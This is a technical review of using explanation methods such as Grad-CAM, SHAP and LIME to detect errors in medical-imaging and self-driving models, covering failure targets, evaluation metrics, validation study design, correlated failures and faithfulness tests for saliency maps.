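# Using explanations to detect errors in safety-critical AI: methods, validation and limits in medical and cyber-physical systems

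## What explanation-based checks are and which failures they target

An explanation-based check converts an explanation of a machine-learning model's output into a number or a verdict, and uses it to warn that the output may be wrong. The explanation is usually an attribution map, which scores each pixel or other input feature by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers have proposed such checks for software that reads medical images and for cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as cars, insulin pumps and water plants. The most troublesome errors in both settings are silent failures, which are wrong outputs that look as normal and as confident as correct ones. A detector that uses only the model's own output score (a confidence baseline) needs little computation but will tend to miss silent failures. Explanation-based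 checks are meant to catch some of the errors that the baseline misses.

### A false pneumothorax

Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray it often appears as a thin line where the edge of the lung has pulled away, and a fold of skin can produce a similar line. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested CXR-AID, a commercial program from Fujifilm, on X-rays of patients lying on their backs, with CT scans as the reference. The program marked a pneumothorax in 19 of 340 half-chests that had none, and skin folds caused ten of these errors. In one published example, the program's coloured overlay highlights the fold, while the CT scan shows no pneumothorax.

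High confidence does not rule out such errors. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* covers another product, AI-Rad Companion, which gives its findings a confidence score of up to 10. Of the pneumothorax findings scored 10, 70% were false. That percentage is partly due to the condition's rarity, since only 2% of the cohort had a pneumothorax, but a doctor cannot tell from the score that most such findings were false. Skin folds do not mislead every product, however. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately filled a test set with skin folds, and a third product still reached an AUROC of 0.965 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one).

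The skin-fold error could pass a check that the model's evidence comes from the chest, because the fold lies over the chest, about where the edge of a collapsed lung might lie. This assumes an attribution map that highlights the same place as CXR-AID's overlay, which colours regions by probability and does not necessarily show attribution. A radiologist can sometimes recognise a fold by following its line beyond the ribs, but that evidence comes from the X-ray, and the map would only show where to look.

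### The kinds of explanation

*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) divides attribution methods into those that use gradients and those that alter the input and record how the output changes. If S(x) is the model's score for some finding on image x, the input gradient |∂S/∂x| measures how strongly the score responds to a very small change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. The gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because x is large.

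Gradients are also noisy. SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps A: (1/n) Σ A(x + noise). *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes et al., 2022) uses SmoothGrad to predict failures of self-driving cars and calls the averaged map an "attention map". The term, which other driving papers have adopted, does not refer to the attention weights inside a transformer.

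Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the image has become a stack of coarse feature maps Fₖ. It computes ReLU(Σ αₖFₖ), where αₖ is the average gradient of the score with respect to map k, so the result is as coarse as the feature maps. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) fed X-rays of 320 by 320 pixels to a convolutional network and obtained a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

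A feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in a model's output when that feature is added to those before it, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 10% with no information, 30% given fever alone, 20% given low blood pressure alone and 60% given both. Fever adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 30. Low blood pressure adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50, the total rise from 10% to 60%. An image has too many features to try every order, so the values have to be estimated, and SHAP is a family of methods for doing this.

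LIME hides random patches of the image and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores: S ≈ w₀ + Σ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is 1 if patch j is visible and 0 if hidden. The weight wⱼ is the patch's attribution. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies for each explanation and set the hidden patches to zero. Real X-rays don't have such holes, and the response of the model being explained to them may say little about its response to the intact image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists this among several failures that arise when people use a method to answer a question it was not designed for.

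Another kind of explanation uses concepts represented inside the network. If h(x) is the activity of one layer and v is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a concept such as "chest tube", then v · h(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers find such directions from labelled examples or by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can name some of these features. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest tube, which may lie in the same part of the film as the air, so a map can show where the evidence is without identifying it as tube or air.

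To serve as a check, an explanation has to be reduced to a number. Chapagai and colleagues compute enrichment, which is the share of attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and holds 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 1.6; attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1. Stocco and colleagues try the average intensity of the map, its change from one video frame to the next, and the error that an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving makes in reproducing it. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, train a second network to predict the steering error from the whole map.

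### Unfamiliar inputs, spurious cues and wrong outputs

Proposals for such checks pursue three different targets, and a good result on one of them is poor evidence about the others.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the training data. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, give the example of an automated car that encounters a carnival or a cycling race. They also note that image classifiers often produce high confidence on such inputs, which is why engineers don't rely on the output score alone.

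A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without any valid connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia on 34.2% of its films and the other on 1.2%. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital reached an AUROC of 0.861. A network could take the same shortcut, since one trained to identify the hospital did so for more than 99.9% of the films from each. Shortcuts are sometimes visible in a heatmap. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* reproduces one for an enlarged heart that highlights the heart, as it should, but also the word PORTABLE and the marker for the patient's left side.

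The third target is the individual wrong output, such as the skin fold. This is the failure that patients and passengers care about, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs may miss it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) show why in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They took a classifier of small photographs and brightened its test images step by step. The classifier still recognised a cat at the strongest setting, where the image was washed out and unlike the training images, but it labelled a frog in an unaltered photograph as a ship. At twice the normal brightness, accuracy was still 80%, so a monitor that rejected all of those images would have discarded four correct answers for every error it stopped.

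Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the true labels of which images were foreign to the training data, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. The median share caught was below 93% even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new classes of object, which the classifier could not get right. The missed errors were on familiar images. The detector missed more errors when the unfamiliar images came from brightness changes, blur or deliberate attacks. Improving the detection of unfamiliar inputs cannot close this gap, because the simulated detector already separated familiar from unfamiliar images without error.

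A model can also rely on a spurious cue and still be right. The patient in the PORTABLE example had a massive heart and the model was right, but partly for a bad reason, and it would presumably do worse in a hospital that uses portable machines for healthier patients. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts runtime monitors (components that watch a model in operation and raise an alarm or trigger a fallback) by whether they detect a breach of the intended operating conditions, unfamiliar data or model error. The scheme has no separate category for spurious cues, which is reasonable because reliance on a cue is a property of the trained model and not of any one input.

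### Before release, on each case, over time

Before release, engineers have labelled data, time and the freedom to experiment. If a saliency map highlights a marker on an X-ray, they can move the marker and see whether the prediction changes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, researchers swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 positive and a negative X-ray, and the predicted odds of disease shifted with the markers. At this stage the map only has to suggest what to test, so a few false leads do little harm.

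A check that runs on each case during operation has no label to compare against and often has very little time. Chapagai and colleagues computed LIME and SHAP for at most 500 X-rays per hospital and model because the methods require so much computation. A self-driving car must steer on every frame, and *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) questions whether explanation maps are practical for driving, given the computation they require.

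A hospital can also pool a month of explanations and compare them with those from the validation study. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) likewise distinguishes shifts in the aggregate from single unusual inputs. Such a comparison can show that explanations have changed, but not whether diagnoses have become less reliable. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from the hospital that supplied its training data to Stanford, attribution became less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, the pooled figure for concentration on the chest rose.

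### Why a wrong output might have an odd explanation, and why it might not

Most proposals are based on the idea that a model about to fail relies on the wrong parts of the input, or on no part in particular. Stocco and colleagues illustrate this with two attribution maps from a driving simulator. In normal driving, the attribution forms a cluster on each edge of the lane. A few seconds before the car leaves the road, much of it has scattered into the background. They also argue that an attribution map can in principle reveal both fog and a badly trained driving model, because it depends on both the image and the model. A monitor that examines only the camera image can detect fog but not poor training, which leaves the image unchanged.

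Some early evidence suggests that saliency maps, which show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, can help predict its errors. Mohseni and colleagues counted a steering error above five degrees as unsafe and compared predictors trained on these maps with predictors trained on the raw camera images. On straight roads and gentle curves, the map-based predictors caught 42% of unsafe moments and the image-based ones 18%. On the sharpest turns, both caught 68%. These rates are hard to judge because the comparison leaves out false alarms, and a predictor that warned constantly would catch every unsafe moment.

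Explanation-based checks can miss a confident mistake because its explanation may look normal. For example, if a model confidently reports a pneumothorax because it has mistaken a fold of skin over the lung for strong evidence of one, the map will be compact and anatomically sensible. Chapagai and colleagues found this pattern across three hospital datasets. For their convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong findings, and fewer than 3% of findings fell below the level of an evenly spread map.

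This is partly because many convolutional networks end by averaging their feature maps and applying a linear layer. For these networks, the Grad-CAM map before negative values are removed sums, up to a constant factor, to HW(z − b), where z is the class score, b is a constant and HW is the number of cells in the map. The total attribution therefore repeats the class score, which the confidence baseline already uses. Only the position of the attribution could add information, and it helps only if errors draw on different parts of the image from correct answers. Errors caused by a hospital label in the corner of the film meet this condition, but errors caused by a skin fold do not. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that other summaries, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might behave differently from enrichment.

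A cue can also be too diffuse to see. When Zech and colleagues mapped the evidence for a film's hospital of origin, many regions of the image contributed, and they had to subtract the average before markers stood out. A missed finding may leave the doctor with no explanation to inspect. CXR-AID draws its overlay only when it detects something, and it missed 38 of the 114 pneumothoraces that Nakamura and colleagues studied. An engineer with access to the model could still compute a map for the finding it rejected.

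### What an alarm can lead to

In radiology, the natural response to an alarm is human review, in which someone reads the film again or orders a CT scan. The system may also abstain and give no output for that case. Guérin and colleagues describe the tradeoff in terms from dependability engineering, where a missed error reduces safety and a needless rejection reduces availability, meaning the system's readiness to deliver correct service. Hospitals can often tolerate some loss of availability if staff have time for the rejected cases.

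Moving machines have fewer ways to respond to a warning. Stocco and colleagues send the warning to the main driving software or to the human driver, who then takes control. Without an attentive driver, the system needs its own fallback, such as a safe stop, in which a car pulls over or an industrial robot halts. But stopping is not always safe. Dario and colleagues test their method on detecting a runway from an aircraft's camera during landing. An aircraft on final approach cannot halt, but it can abandon the landing and climb away if the alarm comes early enough.

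## Setting the requirement and planning the validation study

Developers should write down the requirement for an explanation-based check before anyone tests the check. Otherwise they can choose the threshold, test set or metric that makes it look best after seeing the results. They start from a hazard and define a corresponding failure that people can label. They then set limits on misses, false alarms and warning time, and specify the fallback that an alarm triggers. Next, they choose simpler detectors for comparison and fix every threshold using data kept separate from the test data. The test should include sites or conditions that the developers did not use for tuning. Finally, they run the check in a silent trial, in real use but before anyone relies on it.

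### From a hazard to a failure that people can label

A hazard is a harm together with the way an error could lead to it. A false report of pneumothorax could lead to a chest tube that the patient does not need, while a missed one could leave a collapsed lung untreated. These hazards need separate limits because a monitor may catch one error well and the other poorly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, give an example from driving, where mistaking a speed limit of 30 for 20 is less severe than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30. The usual evaluation of classifier monitors counts each as one error.

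The failure label has to come from a source outside the monitor, such as a CT scan for a chest X-ray. For a classifier, the label is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. Other outputs can be partly right, so someone has to decide how much error counts as a failure. Dario and colleagues count a landing image as a failure if the model misses the runway or draws a box that does not match it. A box matches if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7 of the total area the two boxes cover. With the more common cutoff of 0.5, some of those failures would count as successes, and the same monitor's measured recall would change.

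An alternative is to grade the failure. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) gives each brain tumour outline a risk of 1 − Dice, where Dice is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. The unit sent for review also matters. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studies software that traces blood vessels in the retina and notes that sending single pixels to a human reviewer produces fragments that may be impractical to review, while sending whole images discards good predictions with the bad.

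Labelling an input as unfamiliar does not establish that the model failed on it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that the stated purpose of most research on out-of-distribution detection is to catch classifier errors, but that this research tests only whether a method separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

### Misses, false alarms and warning time

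Suppose a model makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A monitor catches 80% of the errors and also raises an alarm on 10% of the correct outputs. It gives 400 true alarms (TP) and 950 false alarms (FP), and misses 100 errors (FN):

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 400 / 500 = 80%

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 400 / 1,350 ≈ 30%

About seven in ten alarms are false, because correct outputs outnumber errors by 19 to 1. At a hospital that reads 200 films a day, this monitor would raise 27 alarms, 19 of them false. A department that can reread only 20 films a day could not use it. A monitor that checks every frame of a video at ten frames a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour, even at a false alarm rate of 1%. The requirement should therefore limit the number of false alarms per shift or per hour of driving, as well as the false alarm rate.

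Papers on self-driving cars often combine recall and precision in a score called F3:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall) = 10TP / (10TP + 9FN + FP)

The second form shows that one missed error lowers the score as much as nine false alarms. That ratio is a convention, and the hazard at hand may call for a different one. Precision and F3 also change with the share of errors in the test set, even when the monitor stays the same:

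| Share of errors in the test set | Precision | F3 | F3 of an alarm that never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 89% | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Developers often enrich a test set with errors, which is a sensible way to measure recall. But when half the test cases are errors, a monitor that flags every case can have a higher F3 score than a useful monitor. Developers therefore have to recalculate precision and F3 at the error rate they expect in use.

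The warning time required depends on the fallback action. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, a distance it covers in two seconds before it slows. The alarm must therefore come at least two seconds before the car would reach the collision point, plus the time the driver or software takes to react. A later alarm should count as a miss. A radiologist may have minutes or hours, but an alarm that arrives after the report has gone out is also too late.

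### Metrics that average over thresholds

Recall and precision describe a monitor at one threshold. To compare methods, researchers often use metrics that cover every threshold. Let g(x) be a confidence score that is high when the output is likely to be right, and let the monitor accept an output when g(x) is at least τ. The AUROC for failure detection is then

AUROC_f = P(g(correct) > g(wrong)) + ½ P(g(correct) = g(wrong))

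for a correct and a wrong output drawn at random. It does not depend on the error rate, so it gives no idea of how many alarms would be false.

AUROC_f also leaves out the accuracy of the model. This matters because some detectors require a change to the model, which can change its errors, so each detector is tested on a different set. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, an add-on network that predicts whether the classifier is right, with a baseline that averages the classifier's output over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet had the better AUROC_f on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. But averaging made the classifier more accurate (75.5% against 73.3%), and the baseline came out ahead once the comparison included accuracy.

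They made that comparison with the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

coverage(τ) = accepted outputs / all outputs

risk(τ) = accepted errors / accepted outputs

In the example above, coverage is 86.5% and risk is 100 / 8,650, or 1.2%. Moving the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main metric for failure detection. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) also chooses it, because AURC can use graded failures while AUROC_f requires each case to be labelled as a failure or not.

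Traub, Bungert and colleagues, including Jaeger, later found that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). If n outputs are ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank r adds (1/n)(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n) to the area. With 10,000 outputs, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much as one at rank 5,000, although any threshold that accepts more than half of the outputs lets both through. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, a handful of confident errors on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images gave the better AURC to the method with both lower accuracy and worse ranking.

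Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all outputs instead of by accepted outputs before averaging. The ratio of 14 falls to 2. If a is the model's accuracy,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

With 95% accuracy and an AUROC_f of 0.9, AUGRC is 0.006, so silent failures make up 0.6% of all cases on average over the thresholds. Random scores would give 2.5%. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores by AUGRC instead of AURC, the top three changed on five of six datasets.

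AURC also does not account for the severity of each error. If a missed pneumothorax and a harmless mislabelling swap places in the ranking, AURC stays the same. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that AURC can rank two systems in the opposite order from a metric that includes severity.

FPR95 needs care because papers define it in two ways. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), familiar inputs are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Other papers treat errors as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm when the monitor catches 95% of the errors. The two definitions can give very different values. Suppose 60% of errors score lower than every correct output, and the other 40% are silent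 failures, with scores just like those of correct outputs. If correct outputs are the positive class, the monitor accepts 95% of them and also 95% of the silent failures, which are 38% of all errors, so FPR95 is 38%. If errors are the positive class, the monitor has to reject 87.5% of the silent failures to catch 95% of all errors. It then also rejects 87.5% of the correct outputs, so FPR95 is 87.5%.

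Averages over thresholds are useful for comparing candidate monitors, but the finished monitor will run at one threshold. The requirement should therefore state the recall, false alarms and warning time at that threshold.

### Comparators and the incremental-value test

The first comparator is the confidence baseline, which uses the model's highest class probability. Jaeger and colleagues tested it against methods from several research fields on six image datasets, including wildlife camera photographs and tissue slides. They used ordinary test images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the baseline across this range. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did best when the images came from a wholly different dataset, but did worse than the baseline on subtler changes.

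Developers can also weaken the baseline by accident. When a network is very confident, the computer can round its probabilities to exactly 1, so those outputs can no longer be ranked. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC_f of 0.86 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit. A new method could therefore appear to beat the baseline by nine points when the difference came only from rounding.

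Other useful comparators are a deep ensemble (several separately trained copies of the model, whose disagreement measures uncertainty), disagreement between the model's outputs on flipped or rotated copies of the input, and simple image statistics such as brightness. Some of these take extra computation, as do many explanations, so a fair comparison includes how much each method needs.

An explanation score can detect errors well by itself and still be of no use, because it may repeat the confidence score, as the total of a Grad-CAM map often does. The incremental-value test therefore fits two detectors to the same labelled cases, one without the explanation score E and one with it:

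without: P(error) = σ(β₀ + β₁c)

with: P(error) = σ(γ₀ + γ₁c + γ₂E)

Here c is the confidence score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The developer then compares the two detectors on fresh cases. Chapagai and colleagues use this design for chest X-rays and add a second baseline score, disagreement between altered copies of the image. Studies usually report the difference in AUROC_f, but it is easier to judge against the requirement how many extra errors are caught at the same number of false alarms. In the example above, a rise in recall from 80% to 82% would catch ten more errors in 10,000 cases.

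An extra signal can also make a detector worse. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) detected a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors by combining its confidence with its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. This combination reached an AUROC of 0.924, but adding a third score, the distance between an image's internal features and the average features of its predicted class, reduced the AUROC to 0.881. The 1,000 images used to fit the detectors contained only 76 errors, which may be part of the reason. The experiment covers one dataset and one training run, and feature distance is not an explanation, so the result is mainly a warning against assuming that more signals help.

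Some newer metrics are unsuitable for this test. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) gives each detector two scores, each with its own threshold, and reports the smallest area under the risk-coverage curve that the two thresholds allow. By construction, this area is never larger than the area with a single score, so even an explanation score made of random numbers would pass.

### Thresholds and separate data

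Labels used to make a choice are no longer independent evidence about that choice. Gogulapati therefore uses separate images for each purpose: 45,000 to train the classifier, 2,000 to select its best version, 1,000 to calculate the average features, 1,000 to fit the combined detectors, 1,000 to set the thresholds and 10,000 for the test.

The data should be split by patient, hospital, vehicle or route, because images from the same source resemble each other. Dario and colleagues assigned whole runways to either training or validation, since pictures of the same runway were too similar for a random split. For the same reason, X-rays of one patient should never be divided between the two sets.

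The rule that turns a score into an alarm is part of the monitor, so the developer has to freeze it too. Maganti tried several rules on the same retinal images. Deferring the most uncertain pixels, up to a quarter of each image, removed about 80% of the errors. A rule that gave more weight to pixels near the decision boundary removed 55% of the errors while deferring only 12% of the pixels. A developer who tried both rules on the test data and reported the better one would overstate its performance.

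A threshold may stop working at a new site even if the score still ranks errors well. Maganti's uncertainty scores kept an AUROC above 0.83 on two retinal datasets that the model had not trained on, although the vessel tracing became less accurate. Jaeger and colleagues chose a threshold intended to keep the risk below 15%. It held on test images from the same source but began to fail when they corrupted the images. The external test should therefore report recall and false alarms at the frozen threshold, as well as AUROC_f. If the product will be recalibrated at each hospital, the test should include that step and keep local calibration cases separate from local test cases.

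### How many failures the test needs

The precision of a measured miss rate depends on the number of failures in the test. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero misses in n failures therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it is under 1%, the developer needs about 300 failures without a miss, or about 470 with one miss. A model that is wrong in 5% of cases produces 300 failures in about 6,000 labelled cases. At an error rate of 1%, it takes about 30,000 cases, so validating the monitor of a more accurate model requires more labelled data.

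Few monitors come close to such a claim. The monitor in the example caught 400 of 500 errors, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 76% to 83%.

These calculations assume that failures are independent. The ordinary test set of Dario and colleagues has 2,212 images but only 79 runways, and a fault that affects one image of a runway may well affect the other images of it. They created another 33,180 test images by adding blur, fog, noise and other corruptions, which cover more conditions but show the same runways.

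The rule of 3/n also assumes that the developer chose one monitor in advance. Gogulapati considered 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration-set size, and divided the permitted 5% chance of a wrong guarantee among them. With no observed errors, this raises the 3 in the formula to almost 9. The guarantee was that at most 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on entropy could meet this guarantee while accepting 85% of the test images. With 250 images, the detector that included feature distance could not meet it at any threshold.

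### When the model and its monitor fail together

The rate of silent failures is

P(silent failure) = P(model wrong) × P(no alarm | model wrong)

The second factor, the monitor's miss rate, has to be measured on the model's own errors, because measuring it on other faults and multiplying assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently. If two components each fail on 5% of inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together on 0.25% of inputs. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, they fail together on about 1.7%, nearly seven times as often.

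Safety engineers call this common-cause failure. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes correlated failure between supposedly diverse components as a robust result, replicated in experiments sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry. Neural networks have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports an attempt to train separate networks to fail independently on images of handwritten characters. The correlation between their failures fell below 0.3, but statistical tests still ruled out independence.

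An explanation-based check usually shares much more with the model than a second network does, because it uses the same weights and input. A mistake such as the skin-fold error can therefore carry over into the attribution map.

The runway experiment suggests how shared weights can matter, although its monitor uses internal features and not explanations. On ordinary test images, the monitor caught 20% of the failures. Under the heaviest noise, the model failed on 82% of images and the monitor caught only 6% of those failures. The monitor examines the features of each runway the model detects, so it presumably has nothing to examine when noise prevents any detection. Its performance did not drop under every change, and it caught 34% of failures under the strongest brightness change. A separate monitor, which measured only image properties such as brightness and the amount of edges, caught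 every failure under the heaviest noise, but only by rejecting every image.

A developer can look for shared causes of failure by introducing faults, such as noise, a dirty lens or a badly positioned patient, and recording how often the model and the monitor fail on the same case. If a fault often makes both fail, the system needs another safeguard that the fault does not affect, such as a second sensor or an image-quality test.

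### Safety gained and availability lost

Guerin and colleagues propose measuring the model and monitor together by three quantities. In the simplest case, with N inputs,

safety gain = TP / N

residual hazard = FN / N

availability cost = FP / N

For the example above, these are 4%, 1% and 9.5%. The first two add up to the model's error rate without a monitor. The third is needed because, as *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) observes, a monitor that warns on every input makes the system safe but performs badly. When Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, the combination caught about half of the model's failures and needlessly rejected 31% of all images. They concluded that availability was still too low for safety-critical use.

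Evaluating a monitor frame by frame can be misleading when one alarm changes everything that follows. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with a monitor that stopped the car if the image lost contrast or a detection appeared implausibly. They ran 53 drives with various camera faults. Frame by frame, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Over whole drives, the results were mixed. Without the monitor, 15% of drives ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these. But it also reduced the car's availability, measured by the time the car spent moving, by 80%, because in the simulation a car that stopped for a false alarm never started again.

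A false alarm can also reduce safety directly. In the same paper, a drone that has lost its position looks for somewhere to land, and a monitor rejects landing zones that seem dangerous. If the monitor rejects the only safe zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when measured on single zones, but only 0.108 when measured on where the drone actually landed. The developer of a moving machine should therefore run the model, monitor and fallback together in simulation or on a test track, and count accidents and completed journeys.

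### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the monitor runs on live inputs and records its alarms, but no clinician, driver or control system receives them. The trial shows how many alarms the monitor raises on a normal day, whether it raises them in time, and what happens when an input is missing or in the wrong format. Curated test sets rarely include such cases.

Recall is harder to measure. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that true labels are often unavailable during operation, and that changes in the inputs or predictions then serve as proxies for performance. A proxy cannot show how many errors the monitor missed. Labels from routine care are also a biased sample, because doctors mostly order CT scans for patients they are already worried about. To estimate recall, reviewers have to check the alarms and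 a random sample of the cases without one. This takes a lot of work because cases without an alarm contain few errors, only about 12 per 1,000 in the running example.

The number of failures needed also determines how long the trial must run. If a hospital reads 200 films a day and its model is wrong on 5% of them, the trial would collect 300 failures in a month, provided someone labels all 6,000 films.

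## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

A check can do well in a validation study even if its explanations have little to do with the model. Suppose an attribution map mostly traces edges in the image. The map would look different on a blurred X-ray, and blurred X-rays cause errors, so a check built on it would raise some correct alarms. But the check would give no warning if a faulty software update corrupted the model's weights, because the edges in the images would stay the same. Developers should therefore test the explanation itself for faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model actually computed. An unfaithful map can still be plausible, meaning that it looks right to a person.

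### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a simple test of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The tester computes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and computes the map again for the same image. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original by visual similarity and by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

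Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the model's layers, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomised. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values as it passes back through each ReLU. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result, which a linear model helps explain. For f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which depends only on the weights. Gradient times input is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), so if x₁ is zero, its attribution is zero whatever the weights are. The outline of the image therefore survives in the map. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks of layers, although the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. A check that takes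 absolute values before scoring the map would discard those signs, which were the part that responded to the model.

In a second version of the test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it fitted more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Even for the network trained on the shuffled labels, Guided Backprop gave positive attribution to most of a handwritten digit.

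New methods can fail too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16, a convolutional network, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 between SplitLRP's maps before and after randomisation.

Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out that a method producing random noise would pass with an excellent score, because two noise maps are always dissimilar. They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when later layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, whether its weights are trained or random. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomising that layer leaves much of the output intact.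 When Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions and measured the drop in the output, Guided Backprop did better than the plain gradient. They recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail test, not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

The result can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backprop passed the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Developers should therefore run the test on their own model and images, and on the number that triggers the alarm. If the average enrichment of a set of X-rays is 1.6 with trained weights and with random ones, the check is not measuring anything the model learned.

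### Deleting and inserting pixels

Randomisation tests whether a map depends on the model, but not whether it highlights the pixels that most affect the model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defines two tests for this. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability drops quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area indicates a faithful map.

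A removed pixel needs some replacement value, and that choice can decide the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They compared Grad-CAM with Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and with a random order of removal. Lower areas are better:

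| Replacement for the removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
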